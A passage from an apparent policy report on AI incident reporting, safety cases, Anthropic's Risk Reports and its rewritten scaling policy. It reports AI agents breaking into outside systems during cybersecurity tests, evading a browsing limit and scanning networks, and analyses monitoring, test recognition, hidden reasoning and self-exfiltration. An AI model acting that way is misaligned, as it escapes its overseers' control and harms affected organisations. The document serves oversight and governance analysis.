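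On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed a similar escape around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Matias and Zhang observe that developers had not previously discovered or disclosed such incidents.

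### Objections to reporting

A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The concern is realistic, since California's attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and the White House task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure by describing "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. After these reactions, a company's lawyer might reasonably advise it to disclose less next time.

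Kolt and colleagues and GovAI both suggest safe harbours as a remedy. The regulatory version of Kolt and colleagues' scheme would protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part. It is hard to decide how far the protection should go. If it covers only the report, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI and prove its case with its own records, but could not use OpenAI's account as evidence. If it also covers the conduct in the report, a company could escape liability by reporting what it did, which would weaken its reason to prevent incidents.

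The narrower protection seems better for serious incidents, provided the report is prompt and complete. For near misses that harmed nobody, lawmakers could go further and waive regulatory penalties, as aviation regulators do for unintentional violations. Existing protections are weaker. A California statute exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither appears to stop a court from using a report as evidence.

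Security is another reason for caution, since a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an intrusion. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems and partly because the organisations asked it to. This was reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check that the impact was minimal. A company could give the government a full report and publish a shorter one, which is roughly what Kolt and colleagues propose. The government would then need to store the full reports securely, since together they would attract attackers.

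Companies might also report too much. Developers run so many agents that regulators could miss important violations if every small one required its own report. An agent that uses a link shortener to get around a browsing limit hardly justifies a separate investigation, but a monthly count of such cases would take little work and would show whether they were becoming more common. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Under such a system, companies would have to report serious events and could report minor ones voluntarily.

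Any such division depends on clear definitions, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Under the federal guidance, people can still disagree about which actions are "significant" and which risks are "reasonably foreseeable". The company's own staff will make these judgements first. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents scanning the company's network and decided that the test could continue. If the reporting rule is vague, staff who make that decision will probably also decide that there is nothing to report.

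Regulators could reduce the vagueness by publishing rulings on real or invented cases. For example, they could state whether the visa applications were an incident, and whether they would still have counted as one if the real form had also failed to load. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events and promised its own framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A common standard would be more useful to a regulator than one company's framework.

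### Why more reports may reflect better detection

The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen and what share of them the developer detects. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year and detects and reports 10 percent, then has 50 the next year and detects and reports 60 percent. Its reports rise from 10 to 30 while the true number falls by half. A regulator who treated the increase as a sign of worsening safety would be penalising the developer for improving its monitoring.

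Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the number of incidents a developer reports can depend on which transcripts it searches. Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and those contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

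Regulators should therefore ask when each incident happened and when it was discovered. They also need to know how many agent runs a company searched. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be a much lower rate than four in 141,000, though the larger set includes many runs in which an escape was much less likely.

A regulator can also compare two independent searches to estimate how many incidents a company is missing. If one search finds 20 incidents, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both, the second search found 12 of the first search's 20, or 60 percent. Its 30 incidents are probably about 60 percent of the total, so the total would be around 50. Together the searches found 38 different incidents, which leaves about 12 undiscovered.

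This method would suggest that Anthropic has few serious incidents left to find, because the larger search found all four known ones again. But Anthropic designed that search after it knew about them, and four is a small number to base an estimate on. An outside group that searched the same transcripts without knowing what Anthropic had found would provide a much better test.

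## Published safety cases: Anthropic's Risk Reports

In a safety case, a developer explains in advance why it expects its safeguards to hold. If something later goes wrong, outsiders can look for the mistaken step in the reasoning. Anthropic has published several documents of roughly this kind since October 2025, and METR has reviewed parts of them under varying conditions.

### The four parts of a safety case

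*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of its use, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments are claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results or red-teaming reports, supports those claims.

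The developer has the burden of proof, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the safety case before a major decision, such as a release, and an independent party reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker.

Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in these industries had mostly shown their products were safe by following set design rules, and critics argued that this gave them little reason to examine their systems thoroughly. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do.

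A safety framework is a policy for all of a developer's models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. The safety case also has to justify the framework. A developer that argues a model is safe because it scored below a capability threshold must explain why models below that threshold are safe to release. A system card reports a model's test results and safeguards at launch, often without a full argument that the risk is acceptable. For example, the summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 explains the company's misalignment rating in one sentence and refers readers to a Risk Report for more.

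Suppose a developer wants to let an AI agent do coding work on its internal network. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | One agent, a million coding runs on the internal network over six months, with monitoring on |
| Objective | Monitoring misses no more than 20 escape attempts |
| Claim A, with evidence | Attempts are rare: the agent made none in 10,000 test runs |
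| Claim B, with evidence | Monitoring catches at least 95 percent of attempts: it caught 970 of the 1,000 that staff staged |

If the agent tried to escape in more than about 3 of every 10,000 runs, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts in 10,000 tests. A million runs should therefore produce at most about 300 attempts. Monitoring that misses no more than 5 percent of attempts would miss at most about 15, which meets the objective.

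All of this assumes that the agent behaves in real work as it does in tests. If it can recognise a test and tries to escape in 1 percent of real runs, it will make 10,000 attempts and the monitoring will miss about 500, which is 25 times the limit. Another 100,000 clean test runs would not help, because the agent could recognise those tests too. A reviewer who sees the argument laid out can ask for a different kind of evidence, such as whether the agent behaves worse when researchers make the tests harder to recognise.

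### From the 2025 sabotage report to Risk Reports

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025. They considered the risk that a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intended) would act on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

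Anthropic (2025) cut some passages from the public version of its report because they might help people misuse its models or would reveal commercially sensitive information. Its internal Stress-Testing Team and METR saw the full text, and Anthropic asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2025) also received a draft of the internal team's review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It accepted the report's conclusion but criticised parts of the argument and evidence. Anthropic released both reviews with the report.

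Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to uncertainty because Anthropic had to make its argument before tests could establish whether the policy required one.

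The report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy replaced these single-model reports with regular Risk Reports.

### What the policy requires

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

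For each threat, Anthropic has to describe the evidence about its models' capabilities and behaviour, its mitigations and how well they work, and the risk that remains. It also gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public mission, must also approve it if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway.

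Each report is also a partial check on the one before, because Anthropic must review its past decisions. It reports where its safeguards differed from what the previous report described, and whether its decisions to start using new models internally still look reasonable given what it has learned since. It also lists any missed goals from its Roadmap, a public plan for safety work.

Anthropic has to mark every redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version misleads readers. Readers may still learn very little about what is missing. For example, in the contents list of the first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced one appendix's title with a note that it had redacted the appendix.

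A full external review is mandatory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the report is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic's leaders or the trust decide whether the redactions go that far. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold therefore does not need a full external review.

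Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 report, notes that the trust had not requested one. METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway.

In a full review, at least one outside group sees each section with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days on the evidence, reasoning and redactions. Reviewers may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. They and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic calls this practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

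### An argument from the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the most formal. It makes eight main claims, mostly about Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

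risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

One of Anthropic's arguments about the last factor is that if a model used inside the company misbehaved, staff would probably catch it before reversible damage became a catastrophe. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many harmful attempts to achieve much, and that many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitoring would then detect at least one attempt, and staff could stop the model and repair the damage.

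Even weak monitoring can catch a model that makes repeated attempts. If monitoring had a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt independently, it would catch at least one of 30 attempts about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). But if the model worked somewhere that Anthropic did not monitor, or had found a disguise that always fooled the monitors, 30 attempts would be no easier to catch than one.

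Anthropic supports the argument by describing its monitoring and reporting the results of tests on it. Automated systems search transcripts after the fact, while code review, restricted environments and classifiers are meant to stop some harmful actions before they take effect.

To address the possibility that a model could disguise its actions, Anthropic separately claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control them. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at keeping revealing thoughts out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they did. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

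On these claims alone, Anthropic would have rated the risk from the kinds of misalignment it analysed as very low. It rated the risk as low instead, which is higher than in earlier reports. In its later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Those incidents count against the detection step in particular. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. This shows that Anthropic could have a record of serious misbehaviour for months without anyone noticing. The incidents do not refute the whole argument, since they were far from catastrophic and did not happen in the internal work that the claim covers. But because the argument depends on catching at least one attempt, Anthropic needs to explain why it would detect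 misbehaviour in internal work when it missed it elsewhere.

Two other disclosures in the same report weaken the argument. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, which the second step assumes will be uncommon. Anthropic had also exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. This could teach a model to leave out thoughts that graders dislike, and Anthropic relies on that reasoning to show that its models are not hiding anything. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these facts, which are probably the most useful part of the report for anyone testing its conclusion.

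### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's arguments about automated research than of those about sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR said the same of a revised version that Anthropic sent it in March.

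The first Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. The developer has the burden of proof in a safety case, so the section failed by that standard, although the criticism does not show that the risk was high.

By August the evidence was harder to interpret. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 for the earlier Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Its most concrete tests had also begun to saturate, meaning they no longer measured improvements, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. Anthropic therefore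 rated the risk as low, with less confidence than before, and judged that its models had not reached its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, the last date the Risk Report covered. The disagreement matters partly because an external review is mandatory only if Anthropic itself judges that the threshold has been crossed. If a company and its reviewer can interpret the same evidence differently, the company alone should not decide whether it needs a review.

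The two reviews of the August report were also based on very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could look for gaps in the reasoning but could not check, for example, whether the monitoring caught as much as Anthropic said it did. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers normally could not find out about a vetoed review.

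For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing text. These terms are much better because readers can tell when they are missing part of the case. Jurkovic and colleagues started work before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

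The reviews also came too late to affect many decisions. METR published its criticism of the February section in May and its reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Even the 30 days the policy sets for a mandatory review can be a long time when Anthropic releases new models every few months.

### How far a Risk Report meets the definition

A Risk Report has a clear scope because it covers specified models up to a stated date. Its misalignment section has the kind of argument a safety case needs, with claims broken into smaller ones that a reader can dispute individually. The sections on the other two threats are less formal. All three sections present evidence, though some of it is not public.

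The objectives are the weakest part. Under its policy, Anthropic judges whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, rather than whether the risks are below a limit fixed in advance. A company that expects enormous benefits could accept a risk that most governments would reject. A regulator also can't tell from a rating of "low" how much risk Anthropic would refuse to take. The one in ten million figure that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration is more demanding in this respect, though nobody can currently measure AI risks that precisely.

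Risk Reports also come later than most safety cases. A regulator would usually want to see the argument before a company builds or deploys a system, but Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally on the date the August report covered. The separate analyses of new models partly address this, but for internal models Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks.

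The misalignment section is therefore close to a safety case for systems already in use, but the report as a whole is better described as a regular risk assessment. The report's review of past decisions may be just as valuable to lawmakers, because it records which of Anthropic's earlier judgements turned out to be wrong.

### Assumptions behind the evidence

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by the AI governance researchers Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argues that developers often cannot justify the assumptions behind the conclusions they draw from evaluations. A developer has to assume that it has thought of all the important threats, that its test tasks are good substitutes for the real dangers, and that its testers got the best performance out of the model. If any of these assumptions is wrong, good test results may show very little, however clearly the developer presents them.

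One of Anthropic's assumptions failed in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on platforms where contractors gave feedback on the company's models. The gap was open when Anthropic published its February report, in which it had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk. Staff later read 62 conversations and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But it now rates the risk in February as low rather than very low, because the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems Anthropic did not know about.

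The February argument could have seemed sound. The filters may have worked well wherever Anthropic tested them, and a reviewer who checked every claim might still have missed platforms that the report did not mention.

Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it claims that considering eight routes to catastrophe from misalignment is sufficient. These include sabotage of safety research, models copying themselves out of the company, and hidden flaws in code. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight routes in mind, so the safeguards' success against them is poor evidence of how they would handle an unlisted route. A fairer test would have another group list threats without seeing Anthropic's list, then check how well the existing safeguards handle them.

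Tests can also be poor measures of real danger. The laboratory trial with novices suggested that written questions had overstated how dangerous models were, but a test could as easily miss an ability.

Confirmation bias makes these problems harder to find. Employees who set out to argue that a model is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and stop looking once they have enough. Buhl and colleagues report a related criticism from other industries, that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because they are very difficult to produce and review well.

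An early mistake can also carry through a series of reports. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Opus 4.6 cites experience with earlier models as a reason to expect the new one to be safe, and the August report does the same. If Anthropic had overlooked a subtle form of misalignment in an early model, it could count that model's apparently clean record as evidence that later models were safe.

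A company can reduce this bias by asking someone to argue the other side. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team reviewed the 2025 pilot, and the August report includes a review by Claude. Claude questioned whether training might have taught models to do well on Anthropic's alignment tests without improving their behavior in general. That is a good question, but the report is about whether Claude models can be trusted, so a Claude model's approval of it should not count for much.

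Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, which puts them under the same pressure to be gentle that METR admitted to after the Hugging Face breach. METR's published disagreements are fairly good evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. But METR cannot cover every subject, and a company that disliked its conclusions could choose another reviewer next time. The trust's power to approve reviewers helps only if the trust is willing to use it against management. A regulator could instead assign reviewers from a qualified pool and have developers pay into a common fund, so that no reviewer depended on one company for work.

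Safety cases at least let outsiders challenge the assumptions a developer states. METR identified the section of the February report that did not support its rating, and Mowshowitz explained which step about monitoring he doubted. Both would have been harder if Anthropic had published only test scores and a verdict. Barnett and Thiergart themselves want regulation to make developers state and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. So they object mainly to treating an argument as sufficient when its assumptions lack support.

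This defence does not cover assumptions that nobody has noticed, like the one about contractor platforms. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding that gap without access to Anthropic's systems, which is a strong reason to let reviewers examine more than a report's text. Challenges may also have no effect, because Anthropic's policy does not require it to change a decision when a reviewer finds the argument inadequate.

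Developers could make challenges more effective by stating what evidence would lead them to withdraw each claim. For the claim about detection, Anthropic could publish the maximum share of harmful actions that its monitoring may miss, then ask staff to stage such actions without telling the people who run the monitoring. If the monitoring missed more than that share, the company would have to raise its risk rating or restrict how it used the model.

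## What Anthropic reported learning when it rewrote its policy

Anthropic's original safety framework included a promise to stop developing a model if the necessary protections were not ready. On 24 February 2026, before that situation had arisen, the company adopted version 3.0, which dropped the promise. It also explained what it thought it had learned from two and a half years under the old terms. Lawmakers can read the explanation as a report on a trial, though the company that wrote it also ran the trial, was its subject and then changed the policy being tested.

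### The lessons

Anthropic reported that the policy had pushed staff to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. The company had also found that it could put the full set of protections for its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3) in place at a reasonable cost, and it switched them on in May 2025. It also reported that other developers had soon adopted similar frameworks, and that California, New York and the EU had begun to require developers to publish one.

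Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a capability threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. In biology, its models eventually passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly. The company could then no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies did not resolve the uncertainty, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic applied its protections as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

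Anthropic had also left its fourth and fifth safety levels largely undefined, hoping governments would help with them by the time models became that dangerous. It now thought that a single company might be unable to provide the necessary protections, and that safety had received little attention from the federal government. It could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

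### The evidence for them

The lesson about ambiguous thresholds has the most support. OpenAI had the same problem when it rated ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, and METR and Anthropic later drew different conclusions from the same evidence about automated research. Anthropic's own evidence was weaker, as it cited a large laboratory trial that it had supported but whose results were not yet out.

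It is harder to know whether the policy caused the better classifiers. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections describes what it built, but outsiders can't see what it would have built without the policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He is also unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

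The claim that the strongest protections are out of reach has the least published support. Anthropic quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible". But the new policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, and Anthropic gave no estimate of what SL4 would cost or how long it would take. Karnofsky went further, saying that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, potentially for years. He was well placed to judge this, but a regulator cannot check his judgement.

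Karnofsky adds a lesson that Anthropic left out of its announcement. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capability or that protections were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. This is one person's testimony, but it does not flatter his employer. It may be the most useful finding for lawmakers because it suggests that someone other than the developer should decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

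### From a promise to pause to conditions about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

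Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
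| Helping expert teams make new kinds | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| AI systems with opportunities for sabotage | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
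| Automated research | Pursue a list of safety goals and publish Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and misaligned models |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations to the industry on known weapons and sabotage, though it does not guarantee that it will. On new weapons and automated research, its own plan requires much less than it recommends.

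In two situations, the company still promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. When a single competitor has a better protection at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay its model.

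The difference matters most when nobody knows how careful the competitors are. Anthropic was previously supposed to pause unless it could point to a developer going ahead without equivalent protections, but now it can continue unless it has good evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge this. Karnofsky expects these conditions to do little good or harm as written.

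In April 2026 Anthropic clarified, in response to readers, that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says Anthropic will "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when neither situation applies. This is a statement of intent, and no test result would oblige Anthropic to act on it.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mainly because staff knew that their leaders had publicly endorsed a goal, and less because they feared a pause. Anthropic tried to keep that effect with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals on security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Anthropic (2026) logs every change on the Roadmap's web page and promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot carry it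 out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording. The company also rated its confidence in several goals as moderate or high. These ratings are rough forecasts recorded in advance, and others could score them if Anthropic gave percentages instead.

In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It had moderate confidence that it would do this by 1 January 2027. In October it reported success. It had given an automated system the same eight questions as the outsiders and tested it against three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic had stated the test in advance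 and met it early, which is how a register of goals should work. However, the comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal had included chemical ones, and Anthropic had not yet published the details.

By early April Anthropic had chosen two ambitious security projects, as planned. In one, staff would prototype how the company could work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls. The first phase, an inventory of components with estimates of cost and time, was due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that the same people could work on broader security improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had the inventory and some prototype environments, but had not concentrated on the physical controls. Anthropic explained each step, and its priorities may have been right. But a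 company can almost always say that it preferred other work, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff could have met the May date.

The third case looks more like a partial failure. Anthropic's Constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. The company aimed to have a systematic process for checking training data against the Constitution by 1 October, and to have thoroughly tested its arguments that the models are aligned by the same date. It retired the goal on 19 October. It had published alignment assessments but tested its arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas, although Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Readers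 can see this gap because Anthropic kept the old text online.

### Arguments over the rewrite

Karnofsky always regarded the first policy as a draft, and writes that a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made binding commitments. He mainly argues that a company loses the ability to show that risks are low long before it can convince others that they are high. If it paused in between, it would look alarmist and its competitors would benefit. He also thinks people achieve more when goals are ambitious but achievable, much as a runner may do better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

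Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think that pausing as promised would have meant falling behind, and that keeping the promise but using its exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and report more. But they think it is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that admitting such risks in a Risk Report would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals.

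Mowshowitz is harsher, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but, he writes, "They decide what is a good argument." He sympathises with a company that cannot list every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if the company cannot state any.

This criticism is hard to answer, and Anthropic partly concedes it. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. It concludes that third parties should ultimately decide whose arguments are adequate, which no company can bring about by rewriting its own policy.

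Critics also dispute the premise that the world would be less safe if Anthropic fell behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that a leading company can encourage others to adopt safer practices by setting an example. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that such a company also encourages others to build more powerful AI, which is a bad trade if even the safest available practices are inadequate.

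### Did the trial fail, or did its subject change the terms?

A regulator could conclude from the rewrite that companies will not keep unilateral promises once doing so becomes burdensome, or that this remains unknown because Anthropic changed the terms before the decisive test.

The timing gives some support to the second conclusion. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones go ahead, had not yet arisen. It also revised some commitments around the time they applied or might soon apply. In May 2025, the month it switched on ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, though this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later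 it removed that threshold. GovAI notes that the new policy also omits cyber operations without explanation, although Anthropic had previously been assessing them. The most serious known incidents that summer came from cybersecurity tests. Outsiders lost a measure they might have wanted later, as they did when OpenAI removed persuasion.

None of this proves that Anthropic was avoiding bad results. It argued that insiders mattered little because the main biological threat came from large numbers of users with jailbroken models. It was already writing sabotage reports whether or not a model crossed the research threshold, so a crossing in February would probably have placed little extra burden on it. Karnofsky had also been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it is less likely to have been a last-minute escape. But version 2.2, published three months after he started, kept the commitment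 not to train or deploy, and its readers could not have known that a senior adviser on the policy wanted that commitment removed.

The published reasons also differ somewhat. In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since total risk depends on what every developer does. Karnofsky describes it mainly as a correction of design flaws. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for legislation. If the problem was that competitors had made no such promise, a law binding every developer could restore the old terms. But lawmakers should not copy a rule that triggers a pause at a preset threshold if the rule itself is badly designed.

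Anthropic has since slowed down without any rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the decision did not follow a specific incident. Anthropic had also recently held back the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

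The delay shows that a developer can hold back on its own, at least for some weeks. But Anthropic set no public test for when the delay should end, and said it could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading developer would pause or slow down "by a significant amount" because of a policy like this. To judge that prediction against the delay, we would need to know how long a delay counts as significant and whether the policy played any part in the decision.

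The evidence supports the fairly narrow finding that a company able to change its own promise may do so when it expects the promise to become too burdensome. It does not show that SL4 security was unattainable or that a long pause would have made the world less safe, because Anthropic has not published an attempt at either.

### What outsiders would need to see

In 2026, Anthropic described what it had hoped for in 2023. It would have been better to start the record with the first policy. For example, Anthropic could have written down a 60 percent chance of having its fourth-level protections ready in time, the expected cost, and the evidence that would lead it to give up. Outsiders could then have checked whether Anthropic had named in advance the reasons it gave in 2026.

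For each revision, the company could also record when staff first proposed it, how unreleased models were scoring at the time, and which protections the company had tried to build. The revision would be a finding about feasibility if staff had seriously attempted SL4 and failed while the models were still far below the threshold. If a new model was approaching the threshold and nobody had attempted SL4, the revision would look much more like a way to avoid the test. An outside auditor could inspect any parts of this record too sensitive to publish.

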